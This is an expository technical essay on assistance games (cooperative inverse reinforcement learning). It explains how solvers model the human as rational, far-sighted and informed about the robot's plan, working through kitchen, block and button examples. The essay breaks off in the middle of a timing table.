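# How Assistance-Game Solvers Depend on a Rational, Well-Informed Human

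## Assistance games and the three things a solver assumes about the human

An assistance game is a mathematical model of one agent helping another whose goal it does not know. The players are a human and a robot, where "robot" means any AI system. They share one reward, but only the human knows what earns it, so the robot has to infer her goal from her actions while trying to help. Researchers study these games because people are bad at writing down exactly what they want from a machine, and a capable machine with a badly written objective can do a lot of damage. In an assistance game, the robot has a reason to keep watching the human because it is still learning its objective.

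In 2014, Alan Fern and colleagues described planning problems with a hidden goal, in which the human is part of the robot's surroundings. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the human a player who makes her own choices, and many later papers call the game CIRL after the paper's title. They were reacting to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goal from her behaviour and usually assumes that she acts efficiently and as if nobody were learning from her. This assumption poorly describes someone training a helper, since making a cup of coffee quickly, for example, is a bad way to teach someone how to make it.

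Early assistance games were small, with around ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one inside the video game Minecraft, where the human wants a particular house and the number of possible houses exceeds 10⁴⁰⁰. Solving a game of that size exactly is infeasible, and even much smaller games are difficult to solve exactly. Every practical solver therefore simplifies the problem, and many of the simplifications are assumptions about the human. We need some definitions to state these assumptions and show where they enter the mathematics.

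### The rules of the game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game by these ingredients:

- S, the set of possible states of the world;
- two sets of actions, one for the human and one for the robot;
- T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), the probability that the next state is s′ when the human does a_H and the robot does a_R in state s;
- Θ, the set of possible goals, with θ for the actual one;
- R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), the reward that both players receive, which depends on the goal;
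- P₀(s₀, θ), the prior, a probability distribution over opening states and goals;
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for less.

The game begins with a draw from the prior, P₀, which sets the opening state and the goal. Only the human sees the goal, but both players know the prior, see the state at every step, and see each other's past actions. The robot can't infer the goal from its rewards, because its policy (its rule for choosing actions) takes in only states and past actions. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated version in which the goal may change every round and the robot does see the reward it has just received.

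*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a human and a robot prepare a meal together. The human wants either a sandwich (two bread, one meat) or tomato soup (one bread, one meat, two tomatoes), but she cannot tell the robot which. At each step, each of them prepares one unit of an ingredient or does nothing. Both earn 1 if they make the right meal and 0 otherwise. The state is the count of each ingredient prepared so far, and θ is the recipe she wants.

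Write π_H for the human's policy and π_R for the robot's. The score of the pair is the total reward they can expect, discounted and averaged over the goals the prior allows:

J(π_H, π_R) = the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

This sum includes no reward for the human's teaching or the robot's learning. If the human teaches and the robot learns, it is because a robot that knows the recipe cooks better.

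Versions of the assistance game differ in the order of moves and in what the players can see. In the original game, the players act at the same time. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) lets the human see the robot's action before she chooses her own, on the grounds that people can usually tell what a robot is about to do. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), the human moves first and the robot responds. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) keeps the shared reward but allows parts of the world to be hidden from either player.

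### Beliefs, plans and Q-values

The robot keeps a belief b, which is a probability for each possible goal. It starts from the prior, and after each human action the robot revises it by Bayes' rule:

b′(θ) ∝ π_H(a_H | s, θ) × b(θ)

The robot multiplies each goal's old probability by the chance that a human with that goal would have done what she just did, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose it starts by giving soup and sandwich a probability of 1/2 each. It expects a human who wants soup to reach for bread, meat or tomatoes with probability 1/3 each, and a human who wants a sandwich to reach for bread or meat with probability 1/2 each. If she takes bread, the probability of "sandwich" rises from 1/2 to (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3), which is 3/5.

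The only observation in that calculation is the bread. The thirds and halves come from the robot's human model, the rule its solver uses to predict her actions. With a different model, the robot would reach a different conclusion from the same observation.

If the human follows a fixed rule that depends only on the state and her goal, the robot can treat her as part of the environment. It then faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem for a single agent that cannot see the whole state. The unseen part here is θ, which the robot infers from her actions. Laidlaw and colleagues call this the assistance POMDP. If the human instead adapts to what the robot intends to do, the robot's environment changes every time its plan does. Standard POMDP methods then no longer apply directly, although Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a way to recast even that game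 as a POMDP.

A POMDP solver produces a conditional plan, σ, which consists of the robot's next action and its planned reply to everything the human might do. In Malik and colleagues' kitchen example, the robot prepares meat now. If the human then prepares bread, the robot adds a second slice; if she prepares tomatoes, it adds more tomatoes; and if she prepares meat, it does nothing. Each reply is itself a conditional plan, so σ branches like a tree until the end of the game.

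The Q-value of an action is the expected total reward of taking it now, given how play continues afterwards. Most of the trouble with human models comes from what they assume about that continuation. A human who expects to cook alone values reaching for bread differently from one who expects the robot to respond by getting more bread. Solvers make different assumptions here. The simplest human in Lazarski and Fernández Fisac computes her Q-values as if there were no robot. For Fisac and colleagues, the Q-value depends on the robot's current beliefs, and Malik and colleagues compute it from the robot's conditional plan. All three are legitimate Q-values, but they can rank the same two actions in opposite orders.

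### Best responses and jointly optimal pairs

A best response is a policy that scores highest when the other player's policy is fixed. A jointly optimal pair is a pair of policies that scores highest together. The players share a score, so if either could raise it by changing only their own policy, the pair would not be jointly optimal. Every jointly optimal pair is therefore a Nash equilibrium, in which each policy is a best response to the other, but not every Nash equilibrium is jointly optimal.

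Fisac and colleagues give an example in which a human wants either a blue or a red object and presses a blue or a red button, and the robot sees the press and fetches an object. If both players take each button to mean the object of the same color, the robot always fetches the right one. The same is true if both take each button to mean the other color. Both pairs of strategies are optimal, but if the human follows one and the robot follows the other, the robot always fetches the wrong object. There are also worse equilibria. Suppose the two goals are equally likely, the human always presses blue, and the robot always fetches red. They succeed half the time, but the robot can't do better by changing its strategy alone because her presses carry no information, and she can't because the robot ignores them.

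A solver that finds the best pair of policies shows what the human and robot could achieve together. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their optimal pair is the best the players can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human learns her goal, and that a robot in the real world still has to deal with a partner who may be following a different policy. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues likewise separate the problem of computing a good pair from that of getting two independent learners to arrive at it.

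### Literal and pedagogic behaviour

People who know that someone is learning from them often act differently. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) illustrates this with a robot that watches a person walk somewhere and tries to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed, given that walking on the pavement is. A *literal human* pursues her goal as if the robot learned nothing from watching, so when grass is allowed she is equally likely to take either route. A *pedagogic human* also chooses actions for what they teach, so when grass is allowed she always walks on it.

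The robot sees her take the pavement. Suppose the prior probability that grass is forbidden is one half, and she never walks on forbidden grass. A *literal robot*, which interprets actions as those of a literal human, concludes that grass is forbidden with probability 1 / (1 + 1/2), or two thirds. A *pragmatic robot*, which interprets actions as those of a pedagogic human, is certain that grass is forbidden, because she would have walked on it if it were allowed. If she is literal, that certainty is unfounded, and the pragmatic robot is wrong half the time when grass is allowed.

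Terms vary from paper to paper. Milli and Dragan call the pragmatic robot "pedagogic", while Lazarski and Fernández Fisac number the same humans and robots in a chain: H0, a "solipsistic" human; R1, a naive robot that responds to H0; H2, a pedagogic human who anticipates R1; and R3, a pragmatic robot that responds to H2. The papers also model pedagogy differently. In their experiments, Milli and Dragan give the human an explicit bonus for improving the robot's belief, with a parameter for how much she cares about it. The pedagogic human of Fisac and colleagues gets no such bonus and teaches only to the extent that a better-informed robot does the task better.

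The human can earn more reward overall by giving up a little in her own turn to teach the robot what she wants. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the human first makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot starts with all values of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. When θ is 0.49, two staples earn 1.02 and one of each earns 1, so a literal human makes two staples. A literal robot infers a real preference for staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she had made one of each, the robot would have made 50 of each, worth 50, so she would have given up 0.02 in her own turn and gained 4.1 in the robot's. In the optimal equilibrium, the human makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55, whereas a literal human does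 so only at exactly 0.5.

Real people also make mistakes, and the usual way to model them is Boltzmann rationality. A Boltzmann-rational human chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × Q), where Q is the action's Q-value and β is a positive number sometimes called the rationality coefficient. If two options have Q-values that differ by 2, she picks the better one 73% of the time at β = 0.5, 88% at β = 1 and 99.8% at β = 3. If they differ by only 0.2, she picks the better one 55% of the time at β = 1. The more value a mistake would lose, the less often she makes it, which is much of the model's appeal. As β grows, she approaches a perfect chooser who splits her choices evenly among tied best options. As β shrinks towards zero, her choices become random.

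### Three assumptions behind the word "rational"

Malik and colleagues describe their solver as relaxing CIRL's assumption of human rationality, but they relax only the choice rule. Their human may be Boltzmann-rational instead of perfectly rational, but she still computes her Q-values from the robot's actual conditional plan, through to the end of the game. A person could fall short of that description in ways that the rationality parameter β does not capture.

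One formula can hold all the relevant claims:

probability of a_H ∝ exp(β × Q_h(s, a_H; θ, σ̂))

Here β is *choice quality*, how reliably she picks the best option given the values she has put on them. The subscript h is *foresight*, the number of steps ahead over which she adds up reward (discounting later reward more heavily has a similar effect to reducing h). And σ̂ is *knowledge of the robot*, the plan she believes it will follow. A solver that idealises her completely sets β to infinity, h to the full length of the game and σ̂ to the robot's true plan σ. To know σ, she needs the robot's prior as well as its policy, because a robot that acts on its belief can respond differently to the same action depending on its prior.

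A human can meet any one of these assumptions without meeting the others. A cook might always choose the option she likes best, yet think only about the ingredient in her hand and mistake the robot for a kitchen appliance. Another cook might plan the whole meal but forget that she has a helper and grab the wrong thing one time in five. The engineer who wrote the robot's software knows its policy and prior, but when tired she may be careless and reach for whatever is nearest.

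The distinction matters because the failures behave differently. In the two-button example, suppose the robot uses the reversed convention while the human believes it uses the natural one. The right object is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. At β = 0 she presses at random and gets what she wants half the time. At β = 1 she gets it 27% of the time, and at β = 3 about 5%. The outcome gets worse as β rises because she follows her mistaken plan more consistently. Adding noise to the human model is a poor way to represent a person like this, because noise scatters the modeled actions around the option the solver rates best, while her actions cluster on a different one.

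Fisac and colleagues name rationality and prior coordination as two separate assumptions, neither of them trivial for people. Their own model partly combines the two. They assume that the human can compute the robot's belief or infer it from the robot's actions, and they treat any error in her estimate as part of the noise in her choices. This is reasonable if her errors are small and fall on both sides of the truth, but not if she is badly wrong about the robot's prior.

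Game theorists made a similar distinction long before assistance games were studied. Brandenburger and Aumann (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, proved that two players' conjectures about each other form an equilibrium if both know the payoffs, know that the other is rational, and know the other's conjectures. Rationality does not imply the other conditions. Emmons and colleagues use a separate definition for each kind of shortfall. Their Boltzmann-rational human takes the assistant's policy fully into account but responds to it noisily. Their human who "acts naively" chooses the best immediate reward whenever her choice has no effect on the state of the world, so she never accepts a worse option to send a message. Knowledge of the assistant's policy is a further condition, and it can be partial. A human with well-calibrated probabilities over several possible policies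 can still form calibrated beliefs about the world.

Two papers separate the assumptions in practice. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) models a human who optimises correctly but whose model of the world's dynamics omits the robot's contribution, and it computes the robot's best response to her. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) models a human who mixes habit with Boltzmann choice, and whose beliefs about what others will do need not be correct or consistent with any equilibrium.

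It is hard to tell from a human's behaviour which assumption she violates. The human who values paperclips at 0.49 and makes two staples may be short-sighted and ignore the robot's turn, or she may look ahead well but not know that the robot will learn from her choice. She is a literal human in both cases, and the robot sees the same first move. Explaining how the robot learns would change her behaviour only in the second case. A human model that fits past behaviour well can therefore still go wrong as soon as users find out what the robot is doing.

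### The block game

A small game from Lazarski and Fernández Fisac illustrates most of these assumptions. A human and a robot build a Tetris-like shape out of blocks. The human has put down the first block, and the robot has put the second on top of it. The human then places a third block, either at the side or on top. The robot sees where it went and places the last block, again at the side or on top. The direction the shape faces does not matter, so "side" counts as a single action.

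There are two possible goals. Goal A wants both remaining blocks at the side. Goal B wants one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block earns the team 1 and each wrong block costs it 1, which gives these totals:

| Human's block | Robot's block | Reward under goal A | Reward under goal B |
|---|---|---|---|
| side | side | 2 | 0 |
| side | top | 0 | 2 |
| top | side | 0 | 2 |
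| top | top | −2 | 0 |

The human knows which goal is true. The robot initially assigns probability b to goal A and 1 − b to goal B, and under the standard rules the human also knows b.

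## The exact solution: one planner that programs both players

The block game is small enough to solve by hand. Before anyone sees the goal, a planner could write the human a decision rule, which is a table listing the action she takes for each possible goal. With two goals and two actions, there are four such tables. If she places her block at the side for goal A and on top for goal B, the robot learns the goal from her move and the pair earns 2 every time. When the goals are equally likely, each of the other three tables earns 1 on average, even if the robot replies as well as it can. So the planner picks the first table and tells both players about it.

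Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that the same idea works for any assistance game. They reduce the two-player game exactly to a planning problem for one agent, whose best plan is a jointly optimal pair of policies. But the planner never has to predict what the human will do, because it chooses her policy.

### Why two players are harder to plan for than one

A cooperative problem in which the players see different things is called a decentralized POMDP, or Dec-POMDP. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) compares it with single-agent versions over a fixed number of steps. If one agent sees the whole state, a computer can find the best policy in polynomial time. If part of the state is hidden from that agent, the problem is PSPACE-complete, and the exact algorithms take exponential time in the worst case. With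 two or more agents who see different things, the problem is NEXP-complete. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve it, and an exact algorithm most likely needs doubly exponential time, which grows like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ.

Their proof illustrates the difficulty with a game in which two agents each see a different position on a large grid and name a tile to put there, without knowing what the other saw. They avoid a penalty only if the two tiles could belong to one consistent tiling of the grid. To avoid the penalty for every pair of positions, the agents need policies that together encode a tiling of the whole grid, even though the description of the game is tiny.

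*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the jump from PSPACE to NEXP to the lack of a common belief state. A single agent can summarize its history as a belief about the world. When two agents have private observations, each has its own belief and must also guess what the other believes, including what the other believes about it.

### A coordinator who sees what everyone sees

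Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, showed how to avoid part of this difficulty. They imagine a coordinator who sees only the information that all the players share. The coordinator gives each player a rule, which they call a prescription, for turning private information into an action. It can't choose the actions directly, because the right action for a player may depend on something only that player knows.

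The paper illustrates the saving with two players who both see a shared bit, each see a private bit, and then choose between two actions. A full strategy assigns an action to each of the four combinations of bits, so each player has 16 strategies and there are 256 pairs to compare. The coordinator already knows the shared bit, so for each value of that bit it needs only a rule for each player that maps the private bit to an action. There are four such rules per player, which makes 16 pairs for each value of the shared bit, or 32 in total.

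In a longer game, the coordinator repeats this at every step and updates a belief about everything it cannot see. Nayyar and colleagues prove that any strategies the players could follow correspond to a coordinator strategy with the same expected result, and vice versa. The coordinator is a single agent with a partial view of the world, so its problem is a POMDP.

### What the coordinator does in an assistance game

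In a general Dec-POMDP, the coordinator's hidden state must include each player's private history. A player who receives one of four private signals at each of ten steps has over a million possible histories. An assistance game is much simpler because the only private information is the goal, which the human learns once at the start. The robot has no private information, so its rule is just an action.

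One round then goes like this:

1. The coordinator has the current state s and a belief b over goals.
2. It chooses a decision rule δ for the human and an action a_R for the robot.
3. The human looks up her goal in δ and takes the action δ(θ).
4. The coordinator sees her action, gives probability zero to every goal for which δ prescribes something else, and rescales the rest.
5. The world moves to its next state, and the coordinator chooses again.

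Write V(s, b) for the most reward the pair can expect from state s and belief b onwards. It satisfies

V(s, b) = max over (δ, a_R) of Σ_θ b(θ) × [R(s, δ(θ), a_R; θ) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, δ(θ), a_R) V(s′, b′)]

where b′ is the belief after step 4. All three assumptions about the human are in this one line. The reward and the next state both depend on δ(θ), so she carries out the rule without a slip. The term γV counts everything that happens later, so the rule serves the whole game and not just her next move. And b′ is correct only if she and the robot are using the same δ.

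In Malik and colleagues' kitchen example, the human prepares bread if she wants a sandwich and tomatoes if she wants soup, while the robot prepares bread. Under this decision rule, her taking bread makes the robot certain that she wants a sandwich. The robot described earlier, which expected her to reach for any useful ingredient, raised that probability only from 1/2 to 3/5. If she takes meat, which the rule prescribes for neither recipe, every goal gets probability zero, and the probabilities can't be rescaled to sum to 1. Nayyar and colleagues define their belief update only for events with nonzero probability under the plan.

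Each hidden state in this POMDP combines a world state with a goal, so there are |S| · |Θ| hidden states. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this as their first theorem. A corollary is that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief (plus, for the human, her goal), so the robot doesn't need to remember how it reached that belief.

This corollary applies to two players who both follow the optimal plan. It doesn't show that a belief about the goal is all a robot needs to help an arbitrary person. Nayyar and colleagues make the general point that if one player's strategy uses the full shared history, the other may also need that history to predict her. For example, if a cook tends to repeat what she did two steps ago, a robot that remembers only the state and its belief about the recipe could miss this habit and respond to her less well than if it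 remembered her past actions.

### The cost of a rule for every goal

The hidden state space grows only in proportion to the number of goals, but the set of things the planner can do at each step grows much faster. It must choose one of |A_H| human actions for every goal, and one of |A_R| actions for the robot, which gives

|A_H|^|Θ| × |A_R|

options. With four actions for each player, the numbers are:

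| Possible goals | Hidden states per world state | Planner's options at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 64 |
| 4 | 4 | 1,024 |
| 6 | 6 | 16,384 |
| 10 | 10 | 4,194,304 |

Every extra goal multiplies the number of options by four. The first row is the kitchen, which has three ingredients, the choice to do nothing, and two recipes. Even there, a two-step plan consists of one of the 64 options for the first step and one for each of the four things the human might do. That makes 64⁵, or about a billion, plans before the solver discards any. The robot's part of the plan has only 4⁵, or 1,024, versions, so almost all of the search goes into deciding what the human should do.

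*Decentralized stochastic control* (Mahajan and Mannan, 2013) traces this difficulty to the coordinator method. Ordinary planning searches for the best action at each step, but the coordinator must search for the best function from private information to actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that the reduced problem may still be very hard, and Malik and colleagues conclude that exact methods can handle only very small games in this form. The solver from Malik and colleagues avoids the search over decision rules by computing the human's best response within each planning step.

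### Why an expert makes a poor partner

The reduction also gives a standard for judging simpler assumptions about the human. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes an expert in isolation, who behaves like a literal human. The paperclips-and-staples game shows that she can fall short of this standard even when the robot responds perfectly. In that game, the human makes two items, and the robot then makes either 50 of each kind or 90 of one kind. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely.

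An expert makes two staples when θ is below 1/2 and two paperclips when it is above. After seeing two staples, the robot knows only that θ is below 1/2. Since it will learn nothing more, it should act as if θ were 1/4, its average over that range. Ninety staples are then worth 67.5 and fifty of each are worth 50, so the robot makes 90 staples. By symmetry, it makes 90 paperclips after seeing two paperclips, and its best response to seeing one of each is to make 50 of each.

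A human who takes these replies into account is choosing between 92 staples, 51 of each item and 92 paperclips, as *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) explains. The staples are worth 92(1 − θ) and the mixed bundle is worth 51 whatever θ is, so she prefers the staples only when θ is below 41/92. By the same calculation, she prefers the paperclips only when θ is above 51/92. Between these two limits, she makes one of each.

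The robot has no reason to change its replies in turn, so the two policies are best responses to each other. If the human makes two staples, the robot now infers that θ is below 41/92, with an average of about 0.22, and making 90 staples is still its best reply. If the human makes one of each, the average θ is now 1/2, and making 50 of each is still best.

This pair earns about 69.27 on average over all goals. An expert with the best possible robot earns exactly 69, so expert behaviour can't be part of a jointly optimal pair here. The difference is small because it comes only from the 11% of goals in the middle, where the human gains 2.5 on average and at most 5.

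A solver that improves one policy at a time could also get stuck at an expected reward of 69. Under the uniform prior, an expert makes one of each with probability zero, so the robot's reply to that action doesn't affect its expected reward. If the robot would reply with 90 staples, the human has no reason to make one of each, and the robot has no reason to change a reply it never uses. The two policies are then in a Nash equilibrium. The coordinator avoids getting stuck there because it compares whole pairs of policies.

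The gap can be much larger in other games. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a human who steers a robot around a grid to show it which areas are valuable, after which the robot starts from a random cell and acts alone. The expert demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while the instructive demonstrator, who took the robot's learning method into account, also visited other good areas. The researchers measured regret, the reward lost because the robot had to infer the goal, across 500 randomly chosen rewards. With three features in the reward, average regret was 11.3 after expert demonstrations and 0.2 after instructive ones. With ten features, the averages were 16.1 and 4.3. The instructive demonstrators were programs that had been given the robot's algorithm, so the results show how much teaching can help, but not whether a person would teach this way.

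### What the two players have to agree on

Mahajan and Mannan point out that the coordinator is fictitious. Its calculations use only shared information, so each player can carry them out separately and arrive at the same rules. This works well for two radio transmitters running the same software. But in an assistance game, one of the players is a person. She must either solve the POMDP in her head or follow a table that someone has given her, which takes no foresight on her part.

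The human would also have to accept a plan made before she knew her goal. Suppose a robot can fetch apples, bread or cheese, and she can communicate only by pressing one of two buttons. She wants apples with probability 0.5, bread with 0.3 and cheese with 0.2. The best plan uses one button for apples and the other for bread, and succeeds 80% of the time. When she wants cheese, the plan fails and she would gladly change it, but the robot can't know that she wants cheese.

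The same example shows why the players need a shared prior. If she thinks the probabilities of bread and cheese are the other way round, she will instead plan to press the second button for cheese and the first for apples or bread. The robot still takes the second button to mean bread. They succeed only when she wants apples, which is half the time, although both have reasoned perfectly from their own priors.

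Even a shared prior may not settle which plan to follow. The game with a red and a blue button had two optimal conventions, and a game with four objects and four buttons, with no penalty for pressing any of them, has 24. A solver returns one of them, perhaps because of the order in which a programmer listed the buttons. If the human and the robot each pick a convention at random, the robot fetches the right object one time in four, no better than if it had ignored her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention this problem in a footnote and leave it to future work.

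They cite there *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems* (Boutilier, 1999), which proposes adding the state of a coordination mechanism to the planning problem. The agents can then weigh the risk of failing to coordinate, and may avoid situations that require coordination. This helps when a designer can give all the agents the same mechanism, which is hard to do when one of them is a person.

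Ties are less common when the human's actions are useful in themselves. In the office-supplies game, the players could agree that two paperclips mean "make staples" and two staples mean "make paperclips". That is also an equilibrium, but it earns about 68.3 instead of the natural convention's 69.3, because the human spends her own turn making things she doesn't much want. This gives the players a reason to prefer the natural convention. If she follows it and the robot follows the reversed one, they earn about 24.8, which is less than the 51.5 they would earn if the robot ignored her and always made 50 of each.

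For these reasons, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that computing an optimal pair is "not the same as 'solving'" the game. Their reduction assumes that someone can program both actors to follow one policy, which they call "clearly infeasible in reality", although they suggest the result might help train people to be better teachers. They leave open how two independent actors could arrive at policies that are best responses to each other. In his later thesis, Hadfield-Menell separates two standards for a solution. The first is a robot policy that is a best response to a given human policy, and the second is a pair of policies that are best responses to each other. A designer can aim for the first without controlling the human, but needs to know her policy.

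## Computing the human's best response inside the planning step

When the human adapts to the robot's plan, the robot has no fixed human policy to plan against. Malik and colleagues built a solver that takes one candidate robot plan at a time, computes what a rational human who knew that plan would do, and scores the plan based on that response. The solver still finds a jointly optimal pair of human and robot policies, but it skips the coordinator's search through the human's decision rules.

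### Reading her Q-values off the robot's plan

A POMDP solver scores a conditional plan separately for each state the world might be in, and this list of scores is the plan's α-vector. In an assistance game, the only hidden part of the state is the goal. So α_σ(s; θ) is the total reward the pair can expect from state s onwards if the robot follows the plan σ and the human's goal is θ. The robot doesn't know θ, so it has to average over its belief:

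value of σ at belief b = Σ_θ b(θ) × α_σ(s; θ)

Suppose a plan earns 1 if the human wants soup and 0 if she wants a sandwich. A robot that gives soup a probability of 0.3 values the plan at 0.3. The human knows which meal she wants, so she values it at either 1 or 0. Hadfield-Menell states as a theorem in his thesis that the human's value for a plan is the entry for her goal in the α-vector. The theorem holds because she can see everything. In a general Dec-POMDP, each player is missing some information, so a solver would have to average over a player's beliefs to find what a plan is worth to that player.

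The solver computes α-vectors anyway, so it gets the human's values almost for free. Write a conditional plan as σ = (a_R, v), where a_R is the robot's next action and v is its table of replies. For example, v(bread) is the plan the robot will follow if she takes bread. The solver works backwards from the end of the game, so by the time it evaluates σ, it already has an α-vector for every reply in the table. Her Q-value for an action is then

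Q(s, a_H; θ, σ) = R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) × α_v(a_H)(s′; θ)

where the subscript on α is v(a_H), the robot's reply to that particular action.

### One maximum for each goal

A rational human takes the action with the highest Q-value, so the plan's own α-vector is

α_σ(s; θ) = max over a_H of Q(s, a_H; θ, σ)

This is the modified Bellman update. A Bellman update computes the value of acting now from the values of what can happen next. Malik and colleagues write the modified update for rewards that depend only on the state, and Hadfield-Menell's thesis gives this form, in which rewards can also depend on the actions.

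The coordinator couldn't do this because it had to consider all the goals together. What a slice of bread tells the robot depends on what she would have done if she had wanted soup. Changing her action for one goal could therefore change the robot's reply when she has another. A conditional plan avoids this problem by fixing the replies in advance. Once the robot is committed to adding more bread whenever she takes bread, her best action for a sandwich no longer depends on her action for soup. For a fixed plan σ,

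max over δ of Σ_θ b(θ) × Q(s, δ(θ); θ, σ) = Σ_θ b(θ) × max over a_H of Q(s, a_H; θ, σ)

With four actions and ten goals, evaluating the left side requires comparing 4¹⁰ decision rules, or about a million, while the right side requires comparing four numbers for each goal, or 40 in total.

Malik and colleagues' first theorem is that value iteration with this update returns an optimal robot policy for any assistance game. Value iteration is the standard exact method, and it builds plans from the last step to the first. They prove the theorem by showing that the maximum always keeps the human's best action, so the solver never underestimates a plan's value and discards it by mistake.

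The plan with the highest score at the robot's starting belief forms a jointly optimal pair with the human's best response to it. In any jointly optimal pair, the human's policy is a best response to the robot's plan, so the update scores that plan at the pair's full value. No other plan can score higher, because every score is a value that some pair of policies would earn.

Value iteration also saves memory by keeping only the plans that are best for at least one belief. This is safe with a rational human. If the robot replaces one of its replies with a better one for the belief it will then have, the pair does at least as well as before, and any change the human makes in response can only help.

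Their second theorem is that the update cuts the time and memory for one step of value iteration by a factor of order |A_H|^|Θ|. The time for one step is proportional to the number of actions the planner can choose from, which falls from |A_H|^|Θ| × |A_R| to |A_R|. In the kitchen with four actions and two recipes, the factor is 16. The reduction applies to each of the five choices in a two-step plan, so the number of such plans falls from about a billion to 1,024.

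### One backup in the kitchen

An invented version of the kitchen shows how the update works. As before, a sandwich needs two bread and one meat, and soup needs one bread, one meat and two tomatoes. The game lasts two steps, and both players act at the same time. They earn an undiscounted reward of 1 at the end if they have made exactly the right meal.

Take a plan in which the robot starts with meat, adds bread if the human took bread or did nothing, adds tomatoes if she took tomatoes, and does nothing if she also took meat. The solver begins with the last step. Suppose she took bread first. The kitchen now has one meat and one bread, and the robot is about to add another bread. If she wants a sandwich, she does nothing and the sandwich is complete, which is worth 1. If she wants soup, it still needs two tomatoes and she can add only one, which is worth 0. The same reasoning for her other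 actions gives these Q-values for the first step:

| Her first action | Robot's planned reply | Q-value if she wants a sandwich | Q-value if she wants soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| bread | bread | 1 | 0 |
| tomatoes | tomatoes | 0 | 1 |
| nothing | bread | 1 | 0 |
| meat | nothing | 0 | 0 |

The update keeps the highest number in each of the last two columns. Both are 1, so the plan is worth 1 whatever the robot believes. The update also identifies her best actions, which are to take tomatoes for soup and either take bread or do nothing for a sandwich, without testing any of the 16 decision rules for her first move.

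The human can break the tie between bread and nothing however she likes, because the players share the reward and any two actions that are equally good for her are equally good for the pair. The robot's plan therefore restricts her a little less than the coordinator's, which required her to follow one particular table. She can work out her own part as long as she knows the robot's plan.

### Where the update assumes she knows the robot's reply

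That proviso enters the update through the term α_v(a_H)(s′; θ). The table v lists the robot's actual replies to her actions, so taking the maximum assumes that she knows those replies. The update also includes the other two assumptions. She chooses perfectly because she always takes the maximum, and her foresight is complete because the α-vector counts reward through to the end of the game. She also needs to know the robot's current action, a_R, which she can see if the robot moves first but has to predict if they move at the same time.

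Changing one reply in the constructed plan, so that the robot adds tomatoes after she takes bread, shows how much depends on v. She can now make soup by taking bread first and adding the second tomato herself, but taking bread ruins the sandwich if she wants one. The numbers in the bread row switch from 1 and 0 to 0 and 1, but the highest number in each column is still 1. The two plans therefore have the same α-vector, and the solver has no basis for choosing between them.

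The human has a reason to care which one it picks. Under the changed plan, she can get a sandwich only by doing nothing on the first step. If she expects the original plan and takes bread, the robot adds tomatoes and she gets no sandwich. If she wants each meal half the time and always takes bread when she wants a sandwich, the pair's success rate falls from 100% to 50%. She still chose the best action by her own calculation and looked ahead to the end of the game, so her only mistake is about v.

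For humans who choose imperfectly, Malik and colleagues replace the maximum in the update with an average weighted by the probability of each action, but they keep the same term.

### Doing nothing to ask for a sandwich

In the solution Malik and colleagues describe for their own kitchen, the human sends the same signal as in the changed plan. The robot starts with meat. The human then prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and waits if she wants a sandwich. Malik and colleagues call the waiting pure signalling behaviour because it would only slow her down if she were cooking alone. The robot knows she would have prepared tomatoes for soup, so it concludes from her waiting that she wants a sandwich.

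They explain that she waits because preparing an ingredient would be more likely to confuse the robot. In the constructed game, whether it does depends on the robot's plan. Preparing bread would mislead a robot that follows the changed plan, but it works well with the original one. Hadfield-Menell's thesis also describes a solution of this kind, in which she takes bread for a sandwich and tomatoes for soup. So the solver can find a good signal, but this doesn't show that a person would choose the same one.

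Waiting has a different meaning in ChefWorld, a cooking game from Fisac and colleagues. The human wants soup, but the robot starts out believing that she wants salad. Salad needs chopped spinach, which the soup doesn't contain. On her second turn, she waits instead of adding spinach, and a pragmatic robot infers that she wants soup. A literal robot sees the same actions but doesn't work this out. Fisac and colleagues solved the game by dividing the range of possible beliefs into a grid. Malik and colleagues say this method, unlike their own solver, doesn't guarantee an optimal solution.

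The signals greatly affect the results. Malik and colleagues simulated kitchens with three ingredients and various numbers of recipes, and the optimal pair always made the right meal. When they paired a literal human with a robot that planned for her, the pair failed up to half the time. Both meals in the two-recipe game need bread and meat, so the robot often can't tell from a literal human's first move which one she wants.

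### How much time the update saves

Malik and colleagues timed standard value iteration on the coordinator's problem against value iteration with the modified update. Their first test used two ingredients, so each player had three options per step, which were either ingredient or nothing.

| Recipes | Coordinator's options per step | Standard update | Modified update |
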